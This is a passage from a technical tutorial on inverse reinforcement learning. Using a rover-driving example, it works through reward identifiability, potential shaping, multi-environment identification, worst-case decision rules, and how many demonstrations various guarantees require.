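AIRL is worth considering when nobody can name the features the reward depends on and training a policy in simulation takes little compute. Someone with only eight or ten demonstrations should leave two out of training and check whether the discriminator classifies them as demonstrations. If it attributes most of the moves in those two to the policy, it has memorised the training demonstrations.

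Offline methods are for cases where nobody can model the task or run it again. A laboratory that recorded its demonstrations in a simulator already has the task's dynamics and loses useful information by ignoring them.

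## What no number of demonstrations can settle

With a million perfectly logged drives, the analyst would know exactly how often the rover's driver takes each route, which would remove the error that comes from having only a few dozen drives. Many different reward functions would still fit the driving equally well, and some would send a robot the wrong way on a new map.

### The feasible reward set

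The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal. For a Boltzmann demonstrator, it contains every reward function that produces exactly the observed action probabilities. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the set for an errorless demonstrator with a condition from Ng and Russell. A reward *R* that depends only on the state is feasible if

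$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Here *P_a* is the table of transition probabilities for action *a*, and *P*_π is the same table for the demonstrator's policy. The term (*I* − γ*P*_π)^(−1)*R* gives the value of each state under that policy, so the condition means that no single change of action would lead to better states.

A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because it makes every behaviour optimal. Adding demonstrators does not rule it out. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, constant rewards still meet the condition until the analyst adds constraints, such as one on how much better one demonstrator performs than another.

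The Boltzmann model does exclude the zero reward for our driver, since someone with no preferences would take each route half the time. But Rawat and Rust point out that setting the reward of each action to log π(*a*|*s*), the logarithm of how often the demonstrator takes it, always gives a perfect fit. That reward is nearly as uninformative as zero, because it is behaviour cloning written as a reward function.

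Multiplying every reward by the same positive number only changes the units, like switching from dollars to cents, so the best route stays the same on every map. In the Boltzmann model, doubling every reward has the same effect on behaviour as doubling β, so the drives reveal only the product of β and the rewards.

Adding a constant to every state's reward is also harmless if the task never ends or always lasts the same time. The rover's drives end when it reaches the goal, so the constant can change which route is best. Adding 1 to the reward for every step would cancel the penalty for driving, and the detour around the mud would then carry no penalty.

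*Potential shaping* causes more trouble. We can give each state *s* any number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and define a new reward

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,E[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

which adds the potential the rover gains on each move and subtracts the potential it gives up. Along a trajectory of *T* steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

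With γ = 1, every route from the start to the goal gains the same amount, Φ(goal) − Φ(start), so the best route stays the best. With γ < 1, the Φ(goal) term is discounted by an amount that depends on the route's length, so the ranking of routes is guaranteed to stay the same only if the goal has a potential of zero or the task never ends.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives a short proof for Boltzmann demonstrators. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(*s*), and the Boltzmann probabilities depend only on the differences between action values, so shaping leaves them unchanged. Kang also restates a theorem, from Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 and Cao and colleagues in 2021, that shaping is the only ambiguity left once the analyst knows the policy, the dynamics and the discount. That ambiguity leaves one free number for each state,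 or ten on a grid of two rows of five cells, and no amount of driving can determine them.

Shaping becomes harmful when the dynamics change. Suppose *m* = 5, and the true reward subtracts this penalty on the step the rover takes while in the mud. If the mud cell has a potential of −5 and every other cell has a potential of 0, the shaped reward subtracts the 5 one step earlier, when the rover pushes east in the cell just west of the mud, and subtracts nothing extra in the mud. The short route totals −9 under both rewards.

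Suppose someone lays a plank that takes the rover from the cell west of the mud directly to the cell east of it. The drive then takes three dry steps, for a true return of −3. The shaped reward still subtracts 5 for moving east from the cell west of the mud, which makes the total −8. A planner that uses the shaped reward will therefore take the six-step detour, even though the plank keeps the rover out of the mud.

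This happens because the shaping term in *r*′ was computed from the old transitions. If the analyst knew Φ and recomputed the term for the new transitions, it would cancel again. But when an algorithm returns only one number per state and action, the analyst can't tell which part of that number is shaping.

Economists usually deal with this by fixing the reward of one action in each state, as Lee and colleagues did when they set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, because the model can still fit any behaviour. Rawat and Rust are more worried, because a wrong value can make predictions under new dynamics inaccurate without worsening the fit. Both points are correct, but the warning matters more to anyone who wants to use the reward in a new environment.

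AIRL is designed to learn the split between reward and potential rather than fixing it in advance. But Kang shows that even a perfectly trained AIRL discriminator learns only log π(*a*|*s*), which the action frequencies already give. Anything else AIRL infers comes from its assumptions about the reward and the dynamics.

### Two unknowns and one equation

The rover calculations have assumed that each step costs 1. Let *c* now be the cost of a step, which the analyst doesn't know. (In the calculation about the gamepad, *c* was the effort of turning.) The short route has a return of −(4*c* + *m*) and the dry route −6*c*, so the dry route is better by *m* − 2*c*:

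$$P(\text{dry}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(m-2c)}}$$

If β = 1 and the driver takes the dry route on exactly 750,000 of a million drives, then *m* − 2*c* = ln 3, or about 1.10. A driver with *c* = 1 and *m* = 3.10 fits this, and so does one with *c* = 0.1 and *m* = 1.30. The first would drive about 3 extra cells to avoid the mud, and the second would drive about 13. Another million choices between the same two routes would not distinguish these drivers.

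On a map where a fence makes the detour 6 steps longer than the straight route, the two drivers prefer different routes. For the first driver, the detour carries a penalty of 6 and the mud 3.10, so a robot acting for this driver should cross the mud. For the second, the detour carries a penalty of 0.6 and the mud 1.30, so the robot should take the detour. An analyst who set *c* = 1 for convenience would build a robot that crosses the mud even when acting for the second driver.

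Drives by the same person on the new map would quickly distinguish the two cases, because the first driver would go round about 5% of the time and the second about 67%. For the first driver, the two maps give the equations *m* − 2*c* = 1.10 and *m* − 6*c* = −2.90, whose only solution is *c* = 1 and *m* = 3.10. If β is also unknown, the maps still give the ratio of *m* to *c*, which is all that planning requires.

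The layout of the map therefore matters more than the number of drives. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) computes feasible sets for various grid layouts. Some layouts narrow the set to a thin wedge, while others leave a large region, typically because the best trajectories have similar features. The rover's maps also produce a wedge. If a driver who makes no errors goes round the mud on the first map and through it on the second, *m* must lie between 2*c* and 6*c*.

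### Whether behaviour can separate goals from planning

These calculations depend on a model of how the driver chooses. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could learn without such a model. Their *planner* is whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including every bias and mistake. The observer knows the person's policy perfectly but has to infer both the planner and the reward.

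Armstrong and Mindermann start from the premise that any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. This is true because the planner could be a fixed habit that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. Watching the person in more environments does not help, since the habit can cover those as well. They also cite a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues that whatever policy a robot adopts when it cannot rule out any reward function, some reward function gives it at least half the maximum possible regret.

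The usual way out of such problems is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the planner and the reward. Their next premise is that some absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. Running any planner on its reward produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, and three absurd pairs are only slightly more complicated than the policy:

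- The person wants nothing and acts out of habit.
- The person wants only to do exactly what they do, and succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always fails.

They also show that reversing both the goals and the planning gives an explanation about as simple as the original. The rover formula has this property because it depends only on β*m* and β*c*. A driver with *c* = 1, *m* = 3.10 and β = 1 behaves exactly like one with *c* = −1, *m* = −3.10 and β = −1, on every map. The second driver likes mud and long drives but tends to choose whatever they like less.

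The remaining premise is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that a sensible explanation, one that people would accept as an account of someone's goals and mistakes, is more complicated than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the explanation would have to include how large that effect was for chocolate and for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and in the same person before and after hearing an argument.

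If all the premises hold, a preference for simplicity will not lead the analyst to the person's real goals. The analyst needs assumptions about what people want or how they reason that cannot come from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*.

The conjecture is the easiest premise to dispute, because a sensible explanation can be extremely complicated and still be part of the shortest program that produces the person's behaviour. If people act by planning towards goals, that program may contain the goals and the planning. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer, because each has to include the program and add something to it. But the shortest program for a human brain may not divide neatly into goals and planning, and even if it does, the reversed pair is still about as simple as the real one.

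Another reply is that the same argument would also rule out success in physics. A list of every event in history would fit all the data, yet physicists do well by preferring simple theories. But predicting every event would achieve most of what physics is for, whereas an IRL system could predict every action without identifying which ones were mistakes. Christiano raised the same objection.

A third reply is that people talk about their goals. Someone who says "I should be exercising" while watching television gives evidence that the watching is a lapse. But speech is behaviour too, and we have to assume that the person is sincere. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about each other's wants and mistakes, and conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity. They hope that a few such assumptions, plus enough data, will suffice.

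Armstrong and Mindermann have proved that behaviour alone is not enough to identify a person's reward, but they have not proved that this is still true when a preference for simplicity is added. This hardly matters for the rover, because almost everyone would accept the assumption that β is positive, which rules out the driver who loves mud. Harder tasks need more detailed assumptions, and a wrong one can't be detected from the output. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that a method with the wrong model of how people make decisions still returns a well-defined reward, which may not be the person's own.

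### Learning from several environments

Once the analyst has chosen a model of planning, new environments can remove much of the remaining ambiguity. Amin and Singh proved how much this can remove when the experimenter can set the transitions freely. They assume that the demonstrator is optimal, that the reward depends only on the state, and that the experimenter sees the complete policy in each environment.

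Their procedure first finds the best and worst states through two knockout tournaments. For each pair of states, the demonstrator starts in one and chooses whether to stay or move to the other, which shows the experimenter which is worth more. In every other state, the demonstrator then chooses between staying there permanently and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The experimenter varies α to find the value at which the demonstrator switches between staying and gambling, halving the range of possible values with each choice. On a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, the state's reward is 1 − α at that switching point.

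The number of environments needed grows only with log(*d*/ε), where *d* is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error. For ten states and an error of 0.01, about 15 environments are enough.

A real rover cannot jump to distant cells, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only build walls. They simulated grids of 100 cells in which one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With only one maze, even the best of 100 random ones, the largest error in any cell's reward averaged more than 5. When the experimenter can use several mazes, they propose choosing each new maze to rule out as much of the feasible set as possible in the worst case, and they prove that this takes only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

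Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give exact conditions for Boltzmann demonstrators. With one demonstrator, the analyst can pick any value *v*(*s*) for each state and find a reward to match:

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Two demonstrators with the same reward, in environments with different transitions *T*¹ and *T*² or different discounts, give two such expressions, which must be equal for every state and action. The analyst can recover the reward, up to an added constant, if and only if

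$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_n} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_n}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1$$

where |*S*| is the number of states and *a*₁ to *a_n* are the actions. The rank is the number of independent equations. There are 2|*S*| unknown values, and the one that always stays free is the constant. For ten cells, the rank must be 19.

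The environments don't have to differ much. On a simulated grid of 100 cells, raising the chance of slipping to a random neighbouring cell from 20% to 40% was enough. Noise in estimated transitions can make the rank look higher than it is, so Rolland and colleagues also give a margin that an estimated matrix must clear.

Two demonstrators in the same environment can be enough if their discounts differ. Suppose each state is given a number such that, from any one state, every action leads to the same number on average. The condition is that this is possible only when all states have the same number. The rover's ten-cell grid meets this condition. Every cell touches an edge, so one direction always leaves the rover where it is. Each cell's number must therefore equal its neighbours', which makes all ten numbers equal. The analyst would still have to know both discounts and be confident that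 the two people want the same thing, so asking one person to drive on two maps is usually easier to justify.

Rolland and colleagues point out that the same condition identifies a reward from a single demonstrator if the reward depends only on the state. The rover's reward meets this requirement if the rover waits at the goal. In principle, one driver on one map could therefore reveal *c* through actions that the two-route calculation ignores. For example, a driver who minds each step more will reverse on dry ground less often. But this would mean estimating *c* from rare slips and trusting the Boltzmann model to describe them exactly, so a second map gives better evidence.

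Some rewards are impossible to identify from any number of demonstrators. This happens when part of the state, such as the weather or a stock market, changes independently of everything else. A bonus for windy days, for example, changes no decision, because the demonstrator can't control the wind. For the same reason, failing to identify the reward usually does no harm. On a simulated windy grid, Rolland and colleagues could not identify the reward, but four demonstrators under different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal policy for a new pattern.

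They also prove that a reward carries over to a new environment exactly when watching a demonstrator there would add nothing to what the analyst already knows about the reward. The rover's map with the 6-step detour fails this test, but a map with two patches of mud and a detour of 4 extra steps passes. Taking the detour is better there by 2*m* − 4*c*, which is 2.20 for both candidate drivers. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses the same principle for estimation. A quantity that is equal for every feasible reward can be identified without determining the reward itself.

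Using a few known features instead of a separate reward for every state also helps. In a 400-state model of a company's investments, the rank was 552, but recovering the reward required 799. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three features (sales, existing capital and new investment), they could recover it exactly.

### Acting on a partly known reward

Sometimes the analyst can't collect drives on a second map and still has to decide what the robot should do. Most methods choose one reward from the feasible set, more or less arbitrarily, and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option *x* whose worst result is least bad:

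$$\min_{x}\;\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\;L(r, x)$$

Here 𝓡 is the feasible set, and *L*(*r*, *x*) is the loss from choosing *x* if *r* is the true reward. For a robot in a new environment, the loss is its regret.

On the map with the 6-step detour, crossing the mud is better than going round by 4*c* − 1.10, because *m* = 1.10 + 2*c*. If the analyst is sure that *c* is between 0.1 and 1, the robot loses at most 0.70 by crossing (when *c* = 0.1) and at most 2.90 by going round (when *c* = 1). To minimize its worst-case loss, it should therefore cross. A robot that may choose at random can limit its expected loss to 0.56 by crossing 81% of the time.

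Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest guaranteed loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for the task. It is 0.56 here but zero on the map with two patches of mud, so the same million drives can be enough for one task and not for another. An analyst can calculate the loss before deciding whether to collect more demonstrations.

The answer depends on which rewards the analyst allows into the set. If *c* could be any positive number, the loss from going round would have no limit, while the loss from crossing would never exceed 1.10. A worst-case rule judges each route by its largest possible loss, however unlikely that loss is. Lazzati and Metelli choose this rule because they assume no probabilities over the feasible rewards. An analyst with a prior can compare average losses instead. If *c* = 0.1 and *c* = 1 are equally likely, crossing loses 0.35 on average and going round loses 1.45.

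The guarantee also requires the true reward to be in the feasible set, and whether it is depends on the model of planning. If the driver often went round the mud only because they believed the rover would sink in it, the true *m* could be far below any value in the set, and the robot's loss could exceed the calculated limit.

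## How uncertainty shrinks as demonstrations are added

We cannot separate the rover driver's step cost from their dislike of mud, even with a million drives on one map. If we fix both the step cost and β at 1, as in the earlier calculations, the only unknown is *m*, and each further drive tends to narrow its possible range. How quickly the range narrows depends partly on what we count as a demonstration.

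### What counts as one piece of evidence

The precision of the estimate depends on the number of independent choices that bear on the reward. A choice counts if the person had a real alternative, the alternative differed in the thing we want to measure, and an earlier decision had not already settled the matter. "Forty demonstrations" might mean forty trajectories or forty state-action pairs, which are single rows of a log, but neither is quite a count of these choices.

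Three dry drives and one muddy one make 4 trajectories and 22 state-action pairs. If we treat each drive as a choice between two routes, they contain only 4 independent choices, because the later moves mostly carry out a decision the driver has already made. A long recording can also contain few choices. An hour of driving that passes one patch of mud contains one choice about mud, while ten minutes on a course with twenty patches might contain twenty.

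Counting each row of the log as a separate choice makes the estimate look much more precise than it is. Half a second on the stick can fill 30 rows. If each of the four route choices does so, the log has 120 rows, 90 of them for the dry route. Treating those rows as independent puts *m* between 2.7 and 3.5, but the correct 95% interval, based on four choices, is 0.6 to 7.1.

Separate drives can also depend on each other, because people fall into habits and repeat the last route. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ, where *b* is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If someone makes forty drives in four sessions of ten, and ρ is 0.2, the forty drives carry about as much information as 14 independent ones. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models the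 demonstrations as a Markov chain, in which each step depends on the one before, and derives error bounds that account for this dependence.

Published demonstration counts also need careful reading, because the meaning of "demonstration" can vary even within one paper. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) count one action in one state as a demonstration in their grid tasks, so five demonstrations are five moves. In their continuous tasks, they count a whole trajectory as one demonstration.

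### Four drives, forty drives and four hundred

With β = 1, *m* = 2 + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of choosing the dry route, so any interval for *p* converts into one for *m*. The exact binomial interval excludes a value of *p* if it gives less than a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the observed one, or less than a 2.5% chance of a count at least as low.

| Dry drives | 95% interval for *p* | 95% interval for *m* |
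|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 0.19 to 0.99 | 0.6 to 7.1 |
| 30 of 40 | 0.59 to 0.87 | 2.4 to 3.9 |
| 300 of 400 | 0.70 to 0.79 | 2.9 to 3.3 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.40 to 1 | 1.6 upwards |
| 40 of 40 | 0.91 to 1 | 4.3 upwards |
| 400 of 400 | 0.99 to 1 | 6.7 upwards |

The best estimate is 3.10 in each of the first three rows. After four drives we can't tell whether *m* is above 2, so we don't know whether a robot should go round the mud. After forty drives we do know, and we can also tell that the robot should drive through the mud on the map where the detour takes 4 extra steps, because the upper end of the interval is just below 4.

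From 40 drives to 400, the interval shrinks by a factor of about 3.4. This is close to the square root of ten, as the usual large-sample formula predicts:

$$\text{standard error of } m \approx \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

Errors in independent choices partly cancel, so the error in their average falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, and halving the uncertainty takes four times as many drives. The interval shrinks faster than this between 4 and 40 drives, by a factor of about 4, because with 4 drives the upper limit for *p* is so close to 1 that *m* could be very large.

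Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version for a form of maximum-entropy IRL in which the reward is a weighted sum of *d* features. The squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of trajectories, so the error follows the square-root law. With deterministic dynamics, a demonstrator who fits the model and β = 1, the expected squared error is about *d*/*n* for large *n*. They scale the squared error in each direction by the curvature of the fit, which is how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move that way. The rover has one weight and a curvature of *p*(1 − *p*), which gives the formula above. They also prove that, in this setting, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

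The formula contains *p*(1 − *p*), so a strong preference is harder to measure than a mild one. Measuring *m* to within 0.5 requires about 80 drives for a driver with *m* = 3, but about 2,300, roughly 30 times as many, for a driver with *m* = 7, who takes the dry route 99.3% of the time. The last three rows of the table show the extreme case, in which the driver never crosses the mud. Each tenfold increase in the number of drives then raises the lower limit by between 2 and 3, but the upper limit stays infinite.

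A robot can choose the right route on this map without distinguishing *m* = 7 from *m* = 30. The choice takes the most data when the routes are nearly tied. Showing that a driver with *m* = 2.1 prefers the dry route would take about 1,500 drives, but a robot that chose wrongly would lose only 0.1 per drive. An analyst who requires the right answer in every case will therefore put most of the effort into near ties, where mistakes matter least.

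### Choices that never come up

The square-root law applies only to choices that the recordings contain. Suppose the next site has loose gravel, which the driver has never seen. The weight on gravel does not appear in the probability of any recorded drive, so recording more drives without gravel leaves its estimate where the prior put it. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's terms, the fit has zero curvature in the direction of that weight. The information from *n* drives is *n* times the information from one, so it is also zero for that weight.

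Actions nobody tried are the main weakness of offline IRL. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove in *Reward Compatibility* that if neither the demonstrator nor the people collecting extra data ever took an action, even infinitely many recordings may not show how much return the demonstrator gave up by avoiding it.

Some choices do come up, but rarely. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) bounds the chance that *N* trajectories miss at least one of the states the demonstrator sometimes visits. If there are *S* such states and each appears in a trajectory with probability at least *q*, the chance is at most

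$$S(1-q)^N$$

With ten cells, the rarest of which appears in 5% of drives (*q* = 0.05), the analyst needs 104 drives to bring the upper bound on the chance of missing at least one cell below 5%. Longer drives would raise *q* but take more time to record.

Seeing a state once is enough only if the demonstrator never errs. According to *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all earlier theory on how much data IRL needs assumed this. A Boltzmann demonstrator sometimes errs, so the choice seen in a single visit to the fork might be a mistake. The 104 drives would give the analyst at least one example from every cell, but perhaps only a few from the rarest.

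### A guarantee that requires 65,000 demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching method depends on the demonstrator's average feature totals, which an analyst must estimate from *n* trajectories. We can calculate how many trajectories guarantee a good estimate without assuming anything about how the demonstrator chooses.

Suppose there are *k* features, each between 0 and 1 at every step. With discount γ, a feature's total over a trajectory lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its true value. For feature *i*, it gives

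$$P\big(|\hat\mu_i-\mu_i|>t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where μ̂ is the estimate and μ the true average. The rest takes four steps:

1. Let ε be the largest acceptable loss of return. Allow half of it for errors in the estimated totals, and keep the other half for the robot's imperfect match to them.
2. The combined error stays below ε/2 if the error in every feature is below *t* = ε/(2√*k*).
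3. The chance that at least one feature misses this target is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is 2*k* exp(−*n*ε²(1 − γ)²/(2*k*)).
4. Set this equal to δ, the acceptable chance of failure, and solve for *n*.

The result is

$$n \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

For four features, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, the fraction is 8/0.000625 = 12,800 and the logarithm is about 5.075. The product, rounded up, is 64,963. Trinh and colleagues tabulate exactly this number, along with the requirements for stricter thresholds and for a similar bound by Syed and Schapire:

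| Threshold | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64,963 | 146,166 |
| 0.4 | 101,504 | 228,383 |
| 0.3 | 180,451 | 406,014 |
| 0.2 | 406,014 | 913,532 |
| 0.1 | 1,624,056 | 3,654,126 |

Cutting the threshold to a fifth multiplies the number of demonstrations required by 25, in line with the square-root law. At one demonstration a minute, collecting even the smallest number in the table would take 45 days of continuous driving.

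Most people need far fewer demonstrations, partly because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of each total, which is 0 to 20 when γ = 0.95. It therefore allows for a demonstrator whose feature is always present in one drive and always absent in the next. Someone who repeats one task from one starting point varies much less. If the totals ranged over 2 units instead of 20, the same derivation would require about 650 demonstrations. Steps 2 and 3 also allow for errors in all the features at once, in the most damaging combination. The guarantee must hold for every possible set of true weights, including the set most sensitive to those errors.

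The bound also doesn't account for the alternatives the demonstrator rejected. Trinh and colleagues use this information through Bayesian IRL. They tested their method on 5-by-5 grids with four features, where a program demonstrated the optimal move in randomly chosen states. Their upper limits on the robot's regret came close to zero after five or six demonstrated moves. These limits depend on the Boltzmann model describing the demonstrator reasonably well, whereas Hoeffding's inequality holds for any demonstrator whose attempts are independent and follow the same policy.

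The contrast between six and 65,000 demonstrations is somewhat unfair. The exact match with the formula suggests that Trinh and colleagues used their threshold directly as ε, but ε is an amount of return, while their threshold is a share of the gap in return between the best policy and a random one. If that gap were 10 units, a threshold of 0.5 would correspond to ε = 5, and the older bound would again require about 650 demonstrations, which is still more than most laboratories will record.

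### What the lower bounds count

A concentration bound gives a number of demonstrations that is always enough. A *minimax lower bound* gives a number that no method can do without on the hardest tasks of a given size. The best-known one for IRL comes from Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and concerns estimating the whole feasible reward set. The number of samples must be at least of the order of

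$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+S\Big)$$

Here *S* is the number of states, *A* the number of actions and *H* the number of steps in an attempt, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. Every reward in the true set must have a counterpart in the estimated set that differs from it by at most ε at every state, action and step, and vice versa. The chance of failing to meet this requirement is δ. If the dynamics are the same at every step, *H*³ becomes *H*². Metelli and colleagues also show that sampling every state and action equally often reaches the bound, apart from logarithmic factors.

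The samples counted here are tests of the environment, not human demonstrations. In each test, the analyst picks a state and an action and sees what happens next. Metelli and colleagues assume here that the analyst already knows the demonstrator's policy. For a task with ten states, four actions, 20 steps and fixed dynamics, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, their exact formula gives about 11,700 tests. A simulator can run these without any human input, and an analyst who already knows how the rover moves doesn't need them.

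In an appendix, they reverse the assumptions, so that the analyst knows the dynamics but not the policy. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, asking once per state is enough. If the demonstrator sometimes varies, and takes each action they use at least a fraction π_min of the time, the hardest tasks require at least

$$\frac{S}{4\ln\frac{1}{1-\pi_{\min}}}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

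questions of the form "what would you do here?". With ten states and both π_min and δ equal to 0.05, that is 146. As π_min approaches zero, the number grows without limit, because the analyst can never rule out an action that the demonstrator takes once in a blue moon. For an optimal demonstrator, even one such action changes the feasible set, since it must be exactly as good as the usual one.

Plain imitation also needs more demonstrations when the demonstrator's behaviour varies. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) summarises lower bounds that Foster and colleagues proved in 2024. To come within ε of the demonstrator's return, a learner needs at least on the order of *H*/ε demonstrations from someone who always acts the same way in the same state, but 1/ε² from someone who varies. Halving ε therefore doubles the requirement for a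 consistent demonstrator and quadruples it for a varying one. Because people vary, anyone recording them should plan for the 1/ε² rate.

*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) gives a number of samples that is sufficient to find one reward under which the demonstrated policy is optimal. The samples again serve to estimate the dynamics. The number grows with 1/margin² and roughly with the square of the number of states. The margin measures how clearly the demonstrated actions can beat the alternatives. When it is zero, the number is infinite, because the smallest error in the estimated dynamics can make a demonstrated action appear worse than an alternative that is equally good. As with the driver with *m* = 2.1, the requirement is highest where an error would do the least harm.

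### Scoring rewards by how badly they fit

Lazzati and colleagues avoid this problem by changing what the analyst has to estimate. In their example, someone chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. Two candidate rewards both give the cake 1 and the soup 0, but the first gives the muffin 0.99 and the second gives it 0. Neither belongs to the feasible set, because both make the cake the best choice, but the first is almost right and the second is badly wrong.

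They therefore score each candidate reward *r* by the return the demonstrator would have lost if *r* were true:

$$\bar{\mathcal C}(r) = J^*(r) - J^{E}(r)$$

*J*\* is the best possible return under *r* and *J^E* is the demonstrator's average return under *r*. The first muffin reward scores 0.01 and the second scores 1. The feasible set consists of the rewards that score exactly zero, and an analyst can accept any reward that scores below a chosen threshold.

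They prove that this greatly changes the amount of data needed. Suppose a task has one step, two actions and a million possible states, and the reward is a single weight *w* for taking the first action. If the demonstrator takes the first action in every state, every *w* from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the demonstrator takes the second action in one state, only *w* = 0 is feasible. The analyst must therefore check all million states to find the feasible set. Under the graded score, that one exception adds only a millionth of *w* if all the states are equally common.

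To estimate *J^E*, the analyst averages the return of the recorded trajectories under *r*, and the proof uses the same combination of Hoeffding's inequality and a sum over possible failures as the feature-matching bound. For a finite list 𝓡 of candidates, with the reward at each step scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the number of demonstrations that is enough is

$$\frac{2H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{4|\mathcal R|}{\delta}$$

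With 50 candidates, δ = 0.05 and an ε of one tenth of the largest possible return, the requirement is about 1,700 demonstrations. With 500 candidates it is about 2,100, so a list ten times as long raises the requirement by only about a quarter. If the guarantee must cover every possible reward at once, the requirement grows with the number of states and actions, or with the number of features if the reward is a weighted sum of them. Estimating *J*\* by exploring the environment takes a separate set of trajectories, which the algorithm can collect itself.

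These are also worst-case numbers, so they are better for comparing problems than for planning a recording session. The score has another weakness when the demonstrations come from people. If the rover's driver takes the dry route three times in four, the candidate *m* = 3 scores 0.25, *m* = 30 scores 7 and *m* = 2 scores 0, because a driver with *m* = 2 doesn't care which route they take. The score sensibly ranks *m* = 30 last, but it ranks indifference above the ordinary explanation that the driver prefers the dry route and sometimes slips.

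Lazzati and colleagues offer a second version for imperfect demonstrators, in which the analyst states in advance how much return the demonstrator loses. If we believe our driver loses between 0.2 and 0.4 per drive through mistakes, the rewards that fit perfectly have *m* between 2.8 and 3.6, or between about 1.5 and 1.7. The second range describes someone who would do slightly better by crossing the mud but usually goes round. The analyst can rule out that range only with a model of how people make mistakes. Lazzati and colleagues' theorem requires no more demonstrations for this version than for the first.

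### Planning less far ahead when data are scarce

An analyst with few demonstrations can also try to learn more from them by considering fewer explanations. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) do this by lowering the discount factor. A discount factor of 0.99 makes a planner look roughly 100 steps ahead, and one of 0.9 roughly 10. IRL methods usually take the demonstrator's true discount factor, γ₀, as given, but Xu and colleagues argue that a smaller value, γ̂, often produces a policy closer to the demonstrator's.

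Xu and colleagues argue that planning further ahead can lead to overfitting. They prove that the number of policies that some reward can make optimal never falls as the discount factor rises and the planner looks further ahead. In the class of rewards they study, with *S* states and *A* actions, that number grows from one at a discount factor of 0 to at least (*A* − 1)^(*S* − 1) × *S* as the discount factor approaches 1, under mild conditions. For ten states and four actions, this lower bound is 196,830. A handful of demonstrations isn't enough to tell so many policies apart, so the method may pick one that fits the recorded moves but is wrong elsewhere.

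They bound the loss by the sum of two terms:

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{S\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}R_{\max}$$

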